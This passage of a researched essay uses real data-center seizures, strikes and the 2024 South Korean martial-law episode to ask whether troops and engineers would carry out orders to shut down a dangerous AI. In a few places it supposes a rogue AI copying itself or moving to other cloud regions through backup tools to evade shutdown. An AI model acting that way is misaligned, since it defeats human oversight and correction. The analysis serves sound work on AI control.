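Vodafone also said that the authorities could have closed its network themselves, and that service would then have taken much longer to restore. Its engineers therefore had a reason to comply even if they disliked the order. The same argument might persuade engineers at an AI company to obey a shutdown order even if they thought the threat was a false alarm, provided they believed that troops would carry it out if they refused.

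Those who gave the order faced the legal consequences. In May 2011 an Egyptian court fined Mubarak and two other former officials about $90 million for the damage the shutdown did to the economy, though a higher court overturned the fine in 2018.

### Rival accounts of the blackout in Sudan

In April 2023, war broke out between Sudan's army and the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary group. In early February 2024, the country's three main mobile operators went offline within days of each other. People in the telecom industry told journalists that RSF fighters had taken over the companies' data centers in Khartoum and cut service, reportedly to make the companies restore connections in Darfur. The telecom regulator, which was on the army's side, also blamed the RSF. The RSF denied responsibility and accused the army.

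The industry's account is more plausible, because the RSF held much of Khartoum at the time and the blackout hurt areas under army control. But the account comes largely from anonymous sources, and the war had already damaged the networks. Nothing reliable is known about how the fighters received their orders or whether any objected.

If the RSF did seize the data centers, it used them to bargain. A commander who captured a data center running a dangerous AI might do the same, keeping the machines intact and offering to switch them off in return for money or power. The seizure was also less effective than it first appeared, because later in February one operator, Sudani, began restoring service in eastern cities that the army held. Engineers can undo much of what soldiers achieve by capturing one building if they can rebuild the service elsewhere.

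### Iran's strikes on Amazon

On February 28, 2026, after American and Israeli attacks across Iran, Iran launched drones and missiles at neighboring states. On March 1, its drones struck Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Within about a day, drones had directly hit two sites there, and a nearby strike had damaged a third site, in Bahrain. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, published by the British defense think tank RUSI, calls this the first physical attack on public cloud infrastructure. It says the drones arrived before sunrise, but Amazon's log, quoted by 404 Media, records the first impact at 4:30 p.m. Emirates time.

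Firefighters caused part of the first outage by shutting off both the building's power and its generators while they put out the blaze. Amazon then had to wait for permission to turn them back on. A local fire department can therefore shut down a data center, a job that a government might give to an army battalion, and firefighters would have fewer reasons to question it. Attackers may also be able to shut down a data center without hitting the servers. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, who says that destroying some of the chillers, which cool the building, can take a data center fully offline.

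Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into "availability zones", groups of buildings kept apart so that one accident can't disable them all. The strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates, so the usual backup arrangements failed. *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* (Abuwasel, 2026) lists three large banks, two payment companies, the data company Snowflake and the ride-hailing app Careem among the businesses that reported outages. Some of the affected businesses had no real presence in the Middle East and had not known their computing passed through it.

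#### How long the machines stayed off

The damage was much worse than Amazon first thought. On March 1 it expected to restore connections to the first zone within several hours. It later expected repairs in Bahrain to take at least a day, and then warned that recovery in both countries would be prolonged, according to status posts reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). On April 30 neither region could support customers' applications, and Amazon had suspended billing, according to Tech Newsday's *AWS outage in Middle East to last months after drone strike damage* (2026).

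In September, Amazon gave up on recovering data that customers had stored only in one of the Emirates zones. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that the Bahrain region was also effectively offline. According to the status text on StatusGator, Amazon was still working on the other two Emirates zones, including one that had worked normally in early March.

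But most customers were running again by then. They had restored backups in other regions or copied out data they could still reach. Amazon had urged them from the first days to move, and suggested regions in the United States, Europe and Asia. A drone can put a building out of use for half a year without stopping the software that ran in it. If a rogue AI had access to an ordinary customer's backup tools, it could move to another region in the same way.

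#### Doubt about the first hit in Bahrain

RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran meant to hit the two sites in the Emirates, because Iran's strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and a data center is a large target. It is less certain that Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. Amazon said only that a drone had struck close to its building, Fortune (2026) also describes a drone landing nearby, and RUSI attributes the damage to debris. Iran's Fars news agency said that the Bahrain site had been targeted deliberately, to identify the role of such centers in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. Amazon declined to comment on this claim. Heise's *Iran* points out that nobody can verify it and that Iran may have been justifying an accident afterward.

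The first hit was probably an accident or meant for another target, but the later ones were probably deliberate. Amazon said that drones had disrupted its cloud region in Bahrain again on March 23 (Bensinger, 2026, *Exclusive-Amazon says AWS's Bahrain region 'disrupted' following drone activity*). A source told the *Financial Times* that an Iranian strike had damaged Amazon's operations there around April 1 (Pattanaik, 2026, *Amazon's Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say*). Iran's Revolutionary Guard said that it had warned American technology companies of attacks if strikes on Iran continued, and that the United States and Israel had ignored the warning (China Daily, 2026). It also said it had hit an Oracle data center in Dubai, but Dubai's government denied this (Tom's Hardware).

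In July, Iran said it had fired missiles at Amazon's Bahrain sites in retaliation for further attacks, according to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain*. Satellite images later showed damage at two of the sites, according to a Bloomberg analysis summarized by OODA Loop. The first attack had disabled only one zone, so the loss of the whole region resulted from several attacks over about four months.

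#### What the Iranian crews could have known

RUSI suggests three motives for the strikes: to harm the Gulf states and American companies, to disrupt or learn about military computing, and to unsettle ordinary people by interrupting their banking and shopping. It thinks Iran very probably did not know whether American or Israeli forces used the buildings. The people who launched the drones presumably knew even less. Like an air crew ordered to bomb a data center because it holds a rogue AI, they could not check the reason they were given. But the Iranians were at war and the buildings belonged to an enemy country's company, so they probably needed less persuading than the air crew would.

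RUSI also leaves open whether the decision was made by Iran's surviving leaders or by a more junior commander acting on his own authority. If it was a junior commander, there may have been no specific order from above to refuse. Delegating the decision means fewer people must comply, which would make a strike on an AI more likely. It would also make a mistaken strike more likely.

The Iranian strikes had a precursor in the Spanish-American War of 1898, when the US Navy cut a British company's undersea telegraph cables to disrupt Spanish military messages. Abuwasel notes that a tribunal later ruled that the United States owed the company nothing. The crews who cut the cables off Cienfuegos, Cuba, volunteered and worked from small boats under fire, and 52 of them received the Medal of Honor. The sailors were willing to risk their lives to destroy a neutral company's network, at least when the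 enemy was using it.

### Strikes on data centers in Tehran

American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on March 5, 2026, according to Lawfare. Pulse's *The Iran War Is Bringing a New Target Into Focus* traces the report to Holistic Resilience, a nonprofit. SMEX, a digital rights group, says one of the two was reportedly linked to the Revolutionary Guard.

On March 11 a missile hit a building in Tehran belonging to Bank Sepah, a state bank. Accounts differ about what the building was. Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026) says it was a digital security center and was destroyed while the bank was processing soldiers' pay. IranWire's *Missile Strike Hits Bank Sepah Branch in Tehran, IRGC Warns of Retaliation* (2026) calls it a branch and reports that Iran's military command blamed the United States and Israel.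 NDTV, citing *The Jerusalem Post*, calls it a data center and says that American or Israeli forces "apparently" fired the missile. Bank Sepah's online banking was down that day, but the disruption had begun the day before, so the missile can't have been its only cause.

None of these reports describes how the crews responded to their orders. They mention no refusals, but reporters had little chance of hearing about one during the war.

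### Police seizures and the CyberBunker raid

Police take servers offline much more often than armies do, usually with a judge's warrant and little publicity. In September 2019, German police raided CyberBunker, a data center in a former military bunker in the town of Traben-Trarbach. Its operators rented servers to customers including drug markets on the dark web, which people reach through anonymizing software. More than 600 officers took part, including members of GSG 9, the federal police's tactical unit, but they did not have to fight their way in. They arrested several suspects at a nearby restaurant, then seized hundreds of servers as evidence. In 2021, a court convicted eight people of forming a criminal organization.

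The raid suggests that police would readily seize a data center if a court had approved it and the owners were suspected criminals. But investigators had worked on the case for nearly five years and could choose a day when the suspects would be out. An AI emergency would not allow such preparation. The seizure also did not reach machines elsewhere. Months later, researchers found that infected computers around the world were still trying to contact the bunker's old internet addresses.

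Officers would also find it harder to accept a raid on a well-known AI company than the one in Traben-Trarbach, which targeted people who rented servers to drug dealers. No minister called that warrant a mistake, and no crowd of customers came to defend the building.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Owner of the target | Legal cover | Known dispute inside the force | Civilian engineers | Reported refusal |
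|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt, 2011 | Telecom companies, private and state-owned | Telecom law | None over the network | Did the work | None |
| CyberBunker, 2019 | Suspected criminals | Court warrant | None | Little role, since police took the servers | None |
| Myanmar, 2021 | Telecom companies, including foreign ones | Powers claimed by the army after its coup | None on the first night | Switched off systems at gunpoint | Staff at one data center resisted, and executives later protested |
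| Khartoum, 2024 | Mobile operators | None, if the RSF was responsible | Unknown | Restored service elsewhere | None |
| Gulf, 2026 | Amazon | Iran said the sites supported enemy forces | Unknown | Moved customers and began repairs | None |
| Tehran, 2026 | A state bank, and reportedly the Revolutionary Guard | Law of war, if the sites were military objectives | Unknown | No known role | None |

The only people known to have resisted were civilians in Myanmar. This may partly be because telecom employees risk less than soldiers by talking to journalists, although all of Reuters' sources there asked to remain anonymous. Civilians also had the most to object to, since the companies were losing their business and the technicians had guns pointed at them, while the soldiers were doing a few hours' work for their usual commanders.

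In almost all of these cases, there is no evidence that the force's leaders disagreed about the order, so the cases mainly show what happens when leaders are united. The main exception is the deployment of troops to South Korea's election servers in 2024. Legal cover seems to have made little difference to whether forces obeyed. German police had a warrant and Myanmar's soldiers were taking part in a coup, but both carried out their orders. The legality of the Gulf strikes is still disputed.

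### What soldiers need engineers for

Soldiers can wreck a data center without help, but they need engineers if they want to stop one system and leave the others running. Suppose a platoon enters a building with 10,000 servers, of which 300 run a dangerous AI and the rest serve hospitals and banks. The platoon can disable every server with wire cutters and explosives, but it needs an engineer to identify the 300.

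The soldiers can't easily tell whether the engineer is being truthful. He could point them to the wrong racks, or shut down the 300 servers after moving the AI to others. Threatening to shoot him can make him act, but it ensures the right result only if the soldiers can check what he has done. They can see that a row of machines has shut down, but not whether the AI is still running in another city. Feaver's problem of monitoring an agent would apply to the engineer as well as to the platoon.

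If a government relies on the engineers, a few who doubt the threat or sympathize with the AI could defeat the order without openly refusing. If it uses only soldiers, it has to accept much more damage, which Myanmar's army found intolerable after half a day. The government could reduce the risk from the engineers by bringing in others from a rival company or a government laboratory, but they would need time to learn how the building worked.

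After the orders had been carried out in Myanmar, Sudan and the Gulf, engineers restored services or moved them elsewhere. This is welcome when the service is a bank, but after a strike on an AI, a single engineer who thought the threat was invented could restore the AI from a backup. The government would therefore need the engineers' cooperation for months after the strike.

### Why quiet refusals are missing

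The known cases probably make forces look more obedient than they are because of selection bias: obedience is more likely to become known than quiet refusal. Monitoring groups around the world can see an outage within minutes when soldiers cut off a network, but they have nothing to detect when a colonel evades the order by saying that his men can't find the building, because the network keeps working.

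An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose governments give 20 orders to shut down networks, and forces obey 12 and refuse or shirk the other eight. All 12 outages become known, but only one of the eight failures does. Among the known cases, forces obeyed 12 times out of 13, or 92%, when the true figure is 60%. If leaders also dropped ten other planned shutdowns because they expected refusals, they got the shutdown they wanted in only 12 cases out of 30, or 40%.

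In February 2021, Myanmar's army proposed a law that would have forced technology companies to store data in the country and hand it over on demand. A digital rights advocate told International Crisis Group that some officials in the communications ministry had privately urged a more moderate approach. The army shelved the draft, though it put parts of it into another law. The officials' dissent could easily have stayed hidden, and similar objections from officers ordered to cut cables would be even less likely to reach a researcher.

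Studies of uprisings often have the opposite bias, because a crowd can see that soldiers have not fired. These studies find a high rate of disobedience, while the cases here include almost no refusals. Soldiers' feelings about machines probably explain some of that difference, but some of it arises because refusals are easier to see in an uprising.

### An enemy's network and one's own

The 2026 strikes are also a poor guide to whether forces would obey an order to attack infrastructure at home. Neither Iran nor the forces that struck Tehran hit buildings that their own banks and hospitals depended on, so the crews did not have to worry about cutting off their own families.

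Leaders also worry about such losses at home. Egypt let the stock exchange's internet provider stay online for three days after the others were cut off. Myanmar's army restored the internet for banks on the first afternoon of its shutdown, and when it began to lift its restrictions in late April, it started with local banks' apps. If an AI were running in the same buildings as a country's payment system, the government might spare those buildings for similar reasons and never order its soldiers to destroy them.

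## South Korea in 2024, when two units were sent to the same servers

On the night of December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops from two commands to take control of the National Election Commission's servers. This is the closest known case to an order against a data center at home, given while the country's leaders disagreed about the threat. A team from the Defense Intelligence Command, which runs undercover agents, entered the commission's headquarters with pistols and held it. The Defense Counterintelligence Command, which looks for spies and disloyalty inside the armed forces, also sent teams, but they did not go in.

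### Why Yoon wanted the servers

Opposition parties won a landslide in the parliamentary election of April 2024, and Yoon suspected fraud. He later gave this as one reason for declaring martial law, though nobody had verified the claims, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ex-minister in S Korea jailed for martial law fiasco role*. His defense minister, Kim Yong-hyun, said troops went to the commission to assess whether the alleged fraud needed investigating, according to The Korea Times' *Some officers, soldiers resisted martial law orders in their own ways*. The commission said it had fixed most of the known weaknesses in its computer systems before the election, but soldiers at the servers could not have judged who was right.

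Kim began preparing weeks earlier. In October and November he gave the names of about 40 agents from the intelligence command's special forces unit to Noh Sang-won, a former head of the command who was by then a civilian. Noh was to set up an investigative unit under martial law. A court sentenced Kim to three years in prison for the leak, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's ex-defense minister sentenced to 3 years in prison* (2026). Moon Sang-ho, who headed the command at the time, received two years for giving Noh agents' names, as 장 (2026) reports in *‘정보사 요원 명단 누설’ 문상호 前사령관 1심서 징역 2년*.

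That night, Yoon gave the order to Kim, who passed it to Moon and to Yeo In-hyung, the head of the counterintelligence command.

### What the two units did

Yoon announced martial law at 10:27 p.m., and the intelligence team was inside the commission's headquarters in Gwacheon, just south of Seoul, within about ten minutes. A week later, Moon told a parliamentary committee that the minister had ordered him on the day of the announcement to have a team ready nearby. Its job was to find the server room and guard it until another team arrived. The soldiers controlled the entrances, photographed the computer system and took the phones of five election officials. Human Rights Watch (2024) also gives the number as five. None of the soldiers is known to have objected.

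Yeo went further and ordered his troops to search for and seize the servers. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how Colonel Yoon Bi-na, the counterintelligence command's legal director, and all six of her colleagues objected. She said the seizure would violate the constitution and the Martial Law Act. She also said a search had to be based on a specific criminal allegation, or a court would treat whatever the troops found as illegally collected evidence.

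The teams set out anyway, but slowly. According to The Korea Times, some soldiers ate instant noodles at a convenience store near the commission, and one officer decided the order was unlawful and turned back at a highway rest stop. At 1:02 a.m. the National Assembly voted to demand an end to martial law, and the troops withdrew.

| | Intelligence command | Counterintelligence command |
|---|---|---|
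| Task | Find the server room, guard it and hand it over, by Moon's account | Search for and seize the servers |
| Preparation | Commander involved in advance, team waiting nearby | More than 100 investigators reportedly called in before the announcement |
| Legal advice | None known | Seven legal officers objected |
| Conduct | Entered armed and took control | Stayed outside |
| Servers removed | None | None |

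Most of the details about noodles and rest stops come from a press release that opposition lawmaker Lee Gi-heon issued six days later. He also alleged that senior officer Kim Dae-woo beat a major who questioned the order and forced him onto the bus. Once martial law had failed, members of the command had an obvious reason to describe any delay as resistance, just as the officers of the Soviet Alpha unit had after 1991.

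Some of the soldiers outside may also have been following orders, at least roughly. Jeong Seong-woo, one of Yeo's senior subordinates, told parliament that after hearing the lawyers he had ordered the teams to wait at a distance and stay out of the buildings. If he did, the decisive shirking happened one level below Yeo.

Lee credited the teams' passive resistance with keeping the servers in the building. That can't be the whole explanation, because the intelligence team controlled the site for more than two hours without removing them. If Moon described that team's task correctly, it was waiting for somebody to take over. Each unit had a different part of the job, so sending two didn't guard against a refusal, and the plan failed when one of them stalled.

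### Why the units behaved differently

Bizhankook's *Why did the Counterintelligence Command and the Intelligence Command take such different paths* is a commentary by a South Korean defense journalist, written soon after that night. It treats the two units' orders as identical and looks to their recent history to explain why they acted differently. The government dissolved and reorganized the counterintelligence command's predecessor after its plans for martial law came to light in 2018. The experts the article cites think everyone in the command had learned from this that even a powerful president would not protect soldiers who took sides in politics.

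Because of this memory, a counterintelligence officer in 2024 could imagine being punished for obeying, whereas in the earlier example with 500 soldiers, only refusing carried that risk. This would have made refusal or delay attractive even if few others joined in. The memory did not stop Yeo, who led the same command, from giving the order, though it may have restrained the people who would have had to carry the servers out.

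The legal advice has the best evidence as an explanation for why the teams stayed outside, because Jeong's account links it directly to that decision. In a similar case that night, Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal director of the Army's 1st Corps, told her superiors that an order to set up a joint situation room with the police was illegal. Won reports that her corps sent no troops, while other corps did. But lawyers can stop an operation only if someone asks them and has time to listen, and the intelligence team was in the building before most lawyers in the country had heard that martial law had been declared.

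Bizhankook attributes the intelligence unit's obedience to Moon's tight control. Earlier in 2024 a civilian employee had leaked the identities of undercover agents, and Moon had openly quarreled with one of his brigade commanders. The article suggests that he came out of both affairs stronger, noting that Kim kept him in his post in a November reshuffle, but it acknowledges that others took the quarrel as a sign of loose discipline. This explanation rests on unnamed experts and suspicions, so it deserves less weight than the legal advice.

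The plotters may simply have chosen people they expected to obey. They had a list of agents and the cooperation of the unit's commander. A hand-picked team might obey regardless of its command's culture.

Secrecy and timing probably mattered too. The intelligence soldiers, much like the troops in Myanmar's data centers, acted before they could learn how anyone else would respond. The counterintelligence teams had longer to watch the news, which showed lawmakers and citizens resisting troops at the National Assembly. Under the coordination model, this gave each of them growing reason to expect that others would hold back and that the president would lose.

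Secrecy also hurt the plotters, because an officer who hasn't been told the plan can delay it just by following the normal rules. Special forces helicopters bound for the Assembly needed clearance to enter Seoul's airspace. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused it three times because nobody would clearly tell him the purpose of the flight, which delayed them by about 40 minutes. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* cites a retired general's complaint that field commanders received only broad instructions such as "occupy the National Assembly".

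The events of one night aren't enough to separate these explanations, because nearly every difference between the units favored the outcome that occurred. The unit that stalled had lawyers who objected, memories of its disgrace in 2018, more time and a more plainly illegal task, while the unit that obeyed had a commander in the plot and a head start. The causes may also have depended on each other. Officers might have consulted the lawyers because they remembered 2018, and the lawyers' advice mattered because the teams had not yet arrived. Telling the causes apart would take a case such as a counterintelligence team sent in at 10:30 p.m. without legal advice, or an intelligence team whose lawyers had objected beforehand.

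### What the police did

South Korea's police chief, Cho Ji-ho, carried out some orders and ignored others. He sent officers to the National Assembly, where police helped seal off the grounds. Police also went to the election commission's buildings. He did not arrest lawmakers, though Yoon called him six times and told him to.

Cho's lawyer said he had defied Yoon three times, according to Asia Business Daily's *Jo Ji-ho's Side*. At a meeting about three hours before the announcement, Yoon gave Cho a sheet of paper listing about ten institutions to be brought under martial law, and Cho tore it up on the way back. Later, Yeo asked Cho to help arrest 15 politicians and to send police to three election commission sites, and Cho told his staff not to track the politicians' locations. Finally, Cho kept Yoon's calls about arresting lawmakers to himself.

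The lawyer's word "disobeyed" overstates what Cho did. Tearing up the paper in private warned nobody, and the lawyer did not say that Cho openly told Yoon he would not make the arrests. By the definitions used here, most of this was shirking. It probably protected people, since the police could have helped find the politicians. But Cho's officers were still at the Assembly's gates while lawmakers tried to get in to vote.

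The trial court was not persuaded and sentenced Cho to 12 years in February 2026. It acquitted Yoon Seung-young, a senior police official who had passed on one of Yeo's requests, because there was too little evidence that he knew of the plan's unconstitutional purpose and agreed to it. A reluctant police chief might likewise put a cordon around a data center and quietly send no one in.

### The trials

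The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025 and counted the search of the election commission among his unlawful acts, according to Korean TOPIK's *South Korea's Court Impeaches President Yoon Seok-yeol* (2025). In February 2026 a criminal court convicted him of leading an insurrection. The acts it relied on included the attempt to control the commission, the blockade of the Assembly and the attempts to arrest politicians, according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*. Yeo and Moon were sentenced in September with three other commanders, The Korea Times reports in *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026).

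| Person | Position that night | Sentence at trial for the insurrection |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol | President | Life |
| Kim Yong-hyun | Defense minister | 30 years |
| Noh Sang-won | Civilian, former head of the intelligence command | 18 years |
| Yeo In-hyung | Head of the counterintelligence command | 18 years |
| Moon Sang-ho | Head of the intelligence command | 12 years |
| Cho Ji-ho | National police chief | 12 years |

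Yeo's subordinates stalled and his unit never entered the commission, but he still received a longer sentence than Moon, whose unit did enter. The court punished Yeo most heavily because he had also tried to have politicians arrested and had known beforehand that martial law had an illegal purpose. A general who passes on an order he thinks is illegal, hoping his subordinates will block it, can't count on a court to credit him with restraint if they do.

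The sentences for insurrection could still change when the appeals court rules on January 26, 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026). Prosecutors again asked for the death penalty for Yoon in October, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). In a separate martial law case, the Supreme Court upheld his seven-year sentence in July, according to ABC News' *S. Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026).

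Another case concerns drones that flew into North Korea before martial law. On December 4, 2026, an appeals court reduced Yoon's and Kim's sentences in that case from 30 years to 23, and Yeo's from 15 to 10. It still found that the flights were meant to provoke North Korea and so create a pretext for martial law, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-President Yoon gets reduced 23-year term over NK drone incursion charges* (2026). South Korean officers who hear of a sudden emergency in future will know that a president once tried to manufacture one. That should make them harder to misuse, but it should also make it more difficult to convince them of a real threat from an AI they can't see.

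The insurrection court declined to treat every illegal declaration of martial law as insurrection, because presidents might then hesitate to command the army when the country faced an imminent threat. Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) explains that Yoon was guilty because he also used force to stop constitutional bodies from working. A president who sent troops to an AI company's data center on weak legal grounds would not necessarily meet that test.

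Several officers who had held back received medals in 2025, including Kim Moon-sang, who had delayed the helicopters. The medals and the prison terms give later officers a reason to think that a court or a new government might side with them if they did the same. But the medals came from a government led by Yoon's opponents, and an officer who stalled could have expected a court-martial if Yoon had won.

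### The proposed right to refuse

South Korea's Framework Act on Military Status and Service requires soldiers to obey their superiors' official orders. In November 2025 the defense ministry proposed amending it to let soldiers refuse "clearly illegal" orders and to bar career penalties for refusing. The proposal is close to the existing idea of a manifestly unlawful order, but adds explicit protection for the soldier.

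Yoo Yong-won, an opposition lawmaker, objected that letting soldiers refuse illegal orders would weaken command. In Asia Business Daily's *Yoo Yongwon Warns Amendment Allowing Soldiers to Refuse Illegal Orders*, he argues that soldiers would have to judge the legality of orders themselves, and that operations would slow whenever one of them had doubts. He would rather punish the commanders who give illegal orders.

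The ministry has since moved toward a compromise. A revised text in February 2026 would let soldiers object when an order's legality is disputed. By June the ministry was considering a procedure in which soldiers would object first, so that someone could assess the order, and could refuse only in certain cases. Hwang (2026), in *Can South Korean soldiers refuse unlawful orders?*, reports that ten lawmakers had submitted their own bill, and that opposition concerns about abuse had made agreement difficult.

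Yoo's argument about speed is weak for an order like the one in 2024. An honest investigation would have lost nothing by waiting until morning for a legal opinion, because the servers would still have been there. The argument is much stronger for an AI that is copying itself, where an hour's delay for review could make the operation fail. His alternative, having courts punish commanders, is also weak because the punishment comes only afterward, and only if the commanders lose power.

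The reform might also have made little difference in Gwacheon. The counterintelligence officers stalled without any new right, and the intelligence team probably had no time to use one. The reform would help most when a soldier has doubts and some time to act on them but fears for his or her career.

### How an order to destroy machines would differ

Yoon wanted the servers intact because he hoped to find evidence on them. Seizing them required transport, specialists and a second unit, and each gave somebody a chance to stall. Destroying them would have been far easier, since the soldiers who reached the server room within minutes could have wrecked the machines long before the Assembly voted, whatever the other unit did. So the servers' survival is weak evidence that disobedience would protect a data center from an order to destroy it.

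The legal objections to an order to stop an AI would also be different. The election commission is an independent constitutional body, and The Diplomat describes it as outside the jurisdiction of martial law. Colonel Yoon's objection about illegally collected evidence would not matter to a government that wanted to stop an AI and was not planning a trial. South Korea's constitution allows martial law in war, armed conflict or a similar national emergency, according to ICONnect, a blog on constitutional law. An AI that was shutting down power stations would fit that description much better than a suspicion about an election held eight months earlier. A lawyer asked about such an order at 11 p.m. might advise the troops to go ahead, or might not know what to advise.

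Soldiers also learned unusually quickly whether the law supported their orders. The Assembly voted two hours and 35 minutes after Yoon's announcement, which gave the troops a respectable reason to leave. In an AI emergency, legislators might need days to hear from experts and might still disagree afterward. Units that waited for a clear signal, as the counterintelligence teams in effect did, would leave the AI running in the meantime.

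## Surveys of troops and experiments on obedience

The South Korean units sent to the election commission faced one order on one night, so nobody can be sure why one obeyed and the other stalled. In a survey, researchers can present the same order to hundreds of soldiers and change one detail at a time, but the soldiers face no consequences for their answers. Laboratory experiments on obedience record what people actually do, but the best known, by the American psychologist Stanley Milgram, tested civilians who took instructions from a scientist.

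### What American troops expect to do

In June 2025, with American troops deployed in Los Angeles during protests over immigration arrests, the Human Security Lab at the University of Massachusetts Amherst surveyed 818 active-duty service members. Charli Carpenter, the lab's director, and Geraldine Santoso reported the results in The Conversation without explaining how they recruited the troops. A random sample of 818 would be accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points. But if the troops volunteered, those who already worried about illegal orders may have been more willing to take part.

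Of the troops surveyed, 9% said they would "obey any order", 9% did not know, and 2% had no comment. According to UMass Amherst (2025), the other 80% understood that they had a duty to uphold the Constitution, human rights and humanitarian law even against orders. Asked about orders they would have to disobey, 26% mentioned harming civilians, and 15% gave other examples, such as torturing prisoners. None of the answers Carpenter and Santoso quote concerned property or equipment.

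Far fewer, between a third and half of the troops, were willing to disobey when the survey asked about a particular order, such as a nuclear strike on a city, the torture of prisoners, or the shooting or starving of civilians. Of those who got the nuclear question first, 69% said they would obey, compared with 56% of those who first answered questions about the duty to disobey unlawful orders. Reminding troops that shooting civilians breaks international law also raised the share willing to disobey by eight percentage points.

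Changing the order of the questions shifted the answers by thirteen points, a large effect that suggests many troops had no settled intention and based their answers on whatever they had just been thinking about. In the earlier example of a battalion of 500, refusing became safe once 200 soldiers did it. A battalion that answered like the first group would have at most 155 refusers, while one that answered like the second could have up to 220. Both counts are probably too high, because they treat everyone who did not promise to obey as a refuser. Even so, a short talk from a military lawyer could conceivably decide whether a mass refusal succeeded. But a government would also brief troops on the danger of the AI, and Carpenter and Santoso do not report testing a message that encouraged obedience.

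Even if most troops would bomb a city, they might resist an order to destroy a company's data center with no one inside. American forces have trained for nuclear war for decades, and some of the troops surveyed may have imagined bombing a country that had attacked first. An order to destroy a data center would be unfamiliar, and soldiers would have no similar justification ready.

Some troops would confront their superiors directly. Others imagined asking questions, creating diversions, leaving without permission or "becoming violently ill". Several of these are forms of shirking that headquarters could mistake for ordinary confusion or bad luck. Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who found in real cases that even indirect disobedience by some troops gives others the courage to disobey, presumably because the others can tell it is deliberate.

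### Senior officers and lawful orders

An order to destroy a data center would probably be lawful, or at least arguably so, which means surveys about plainly illegal orders don't cover the most likely case. Just Security's *What Do Future U.S. Generals Think About Dissent, Disobedience, and Resignation?* describes a survey about legal orders that officers might find immoral. Between August 2020 and May 2021, a researcher sent an anonymous questionnaire to about 1,200 students at three of the five US war colleges, which train officers for senior command. The 221 who replied had served for about 20 years, and roughly three quarters were in the Army. One dean asked the researcher not to name the college, for fear of political reprisals.

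Just over 87% of the officers who replied thought that top commanders could, in some circumstances, disobey a lawful order that was immoral or unwise and still be loyal to a higher good. Feaver's principle that elected civilians have the right to be wrong therefore has little support among them. It may have no more support among ordinary Americans. *No Right to Be Wrong* (2021), an analysis of a June 2019 survey, found that Americans do not accept the basic premises of democratic control over the military.

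The officers also considered several orders that the questionnaire described as lawful.

| Lawful order or decision | Officers likely or very likely to resign |
|---|---|
| Use the military to support one side of the population during civil unrest | 55% |
| Target the families of suspected terrorists in war zones | 52% |
| Detain all citizens who came from "high-threat countries" | 43% |
| Help foreign forces interrogate suspects with methods resembling torture | 39% |
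| Start an unnecessary war with aims that cannot be achieved | 36% |

The officers objected most to taking sides in domestic politics, more than to two orders that would directly harm many more people. A president who ordered the army to seize an AI company's data center would risk the same reaction if one party supported the company and the other wanted it closed.

Most of the officers (53%) would rather resign quietly, which would give other officers little reason to follow. Their resignation would delay the order only until someone else took over. About 35% supported "slow-rolling" an immoral order, meaning carrying it out as slowly as possible, while about 15% would openly disobey it and then resign publicly or wait for dismissal. The model of punishment predicts this preference for slow-rolling where shirking is hard to detect.

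These figures probably overstate resistance to a contested order. The questionnaire described the policy to officers as harmful or ineffective. The detention question, for example, stated that the policy would do little for national security. A colonel ordered to destroy an AI would have to judge the order without being told its effects, and might give the president the benefit of the doubt. Only 18% of the students replied, and those with strong views on dissent may have been the most likely to. The researcher also concedes that critics could point to the lack of high-profile military resignations in protest during Trump's first term.

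### Answers that cadets could hide

Officers may give the answer they think their profession expects. A list experiment reduces this problem by letting people express a view without admitting to it. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups. One group gets a list of, say, four harmless statements, and the other gets the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Officers should follow the president's orders even when they go against democratic traditions." Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, so nobody can tell who agrees with the sensitive one. If the groups average 2.0 and 2.4, the difference of 0.4 implies that 40% agree with it.

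The privacy makes the estimate less precise. If 1,470 people take part, half in each group, and their totals typically differ from the average by about one statement, the estimate of 40% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way. That is roughly four times the margin from asking everyone directly.

*Following Orders or Following the Oath?* (Brooks, Robinson and Urben, 2024) reports a survey of 1,470 cadets in 2019 and 2020. In a list experiment, which let cadets hide their views, many supported following civilian orders even if these conflicted with democratic traditions. The researchers call this attitude "selective endorsement" because the cadets supported professional norms as long as these did not conflict with their party loyalties. *Huntington, Janowitz, or None of the Above?*, an earlier version of the study, describes the participants as students at the US Military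 Academy at West Point and also reports that a significant number put following orders above democratic traditions.

On this evidence, soldiers may be more obedient than they admit when asked directly. A divided government could not count on equal obedience from everyone, because cadets who backed the president's party might be more willing than others to accept an order to shut down a rival's favored AI company. But these cadets were students with no troops to command. Military Times' *First survey of West Point cadets' attitudes about civil-military relations raises concerns* (2020) quotes a critic who called one question "vague" and doubted that the answers showed how cadets would respond to a questionable order. Jim Golby, a former West Point instructor, was not surprised that a minority of young cadets had mixed views and thought it mattered more that officers fully accept civil-military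 norms.

### Sending troops into American cities

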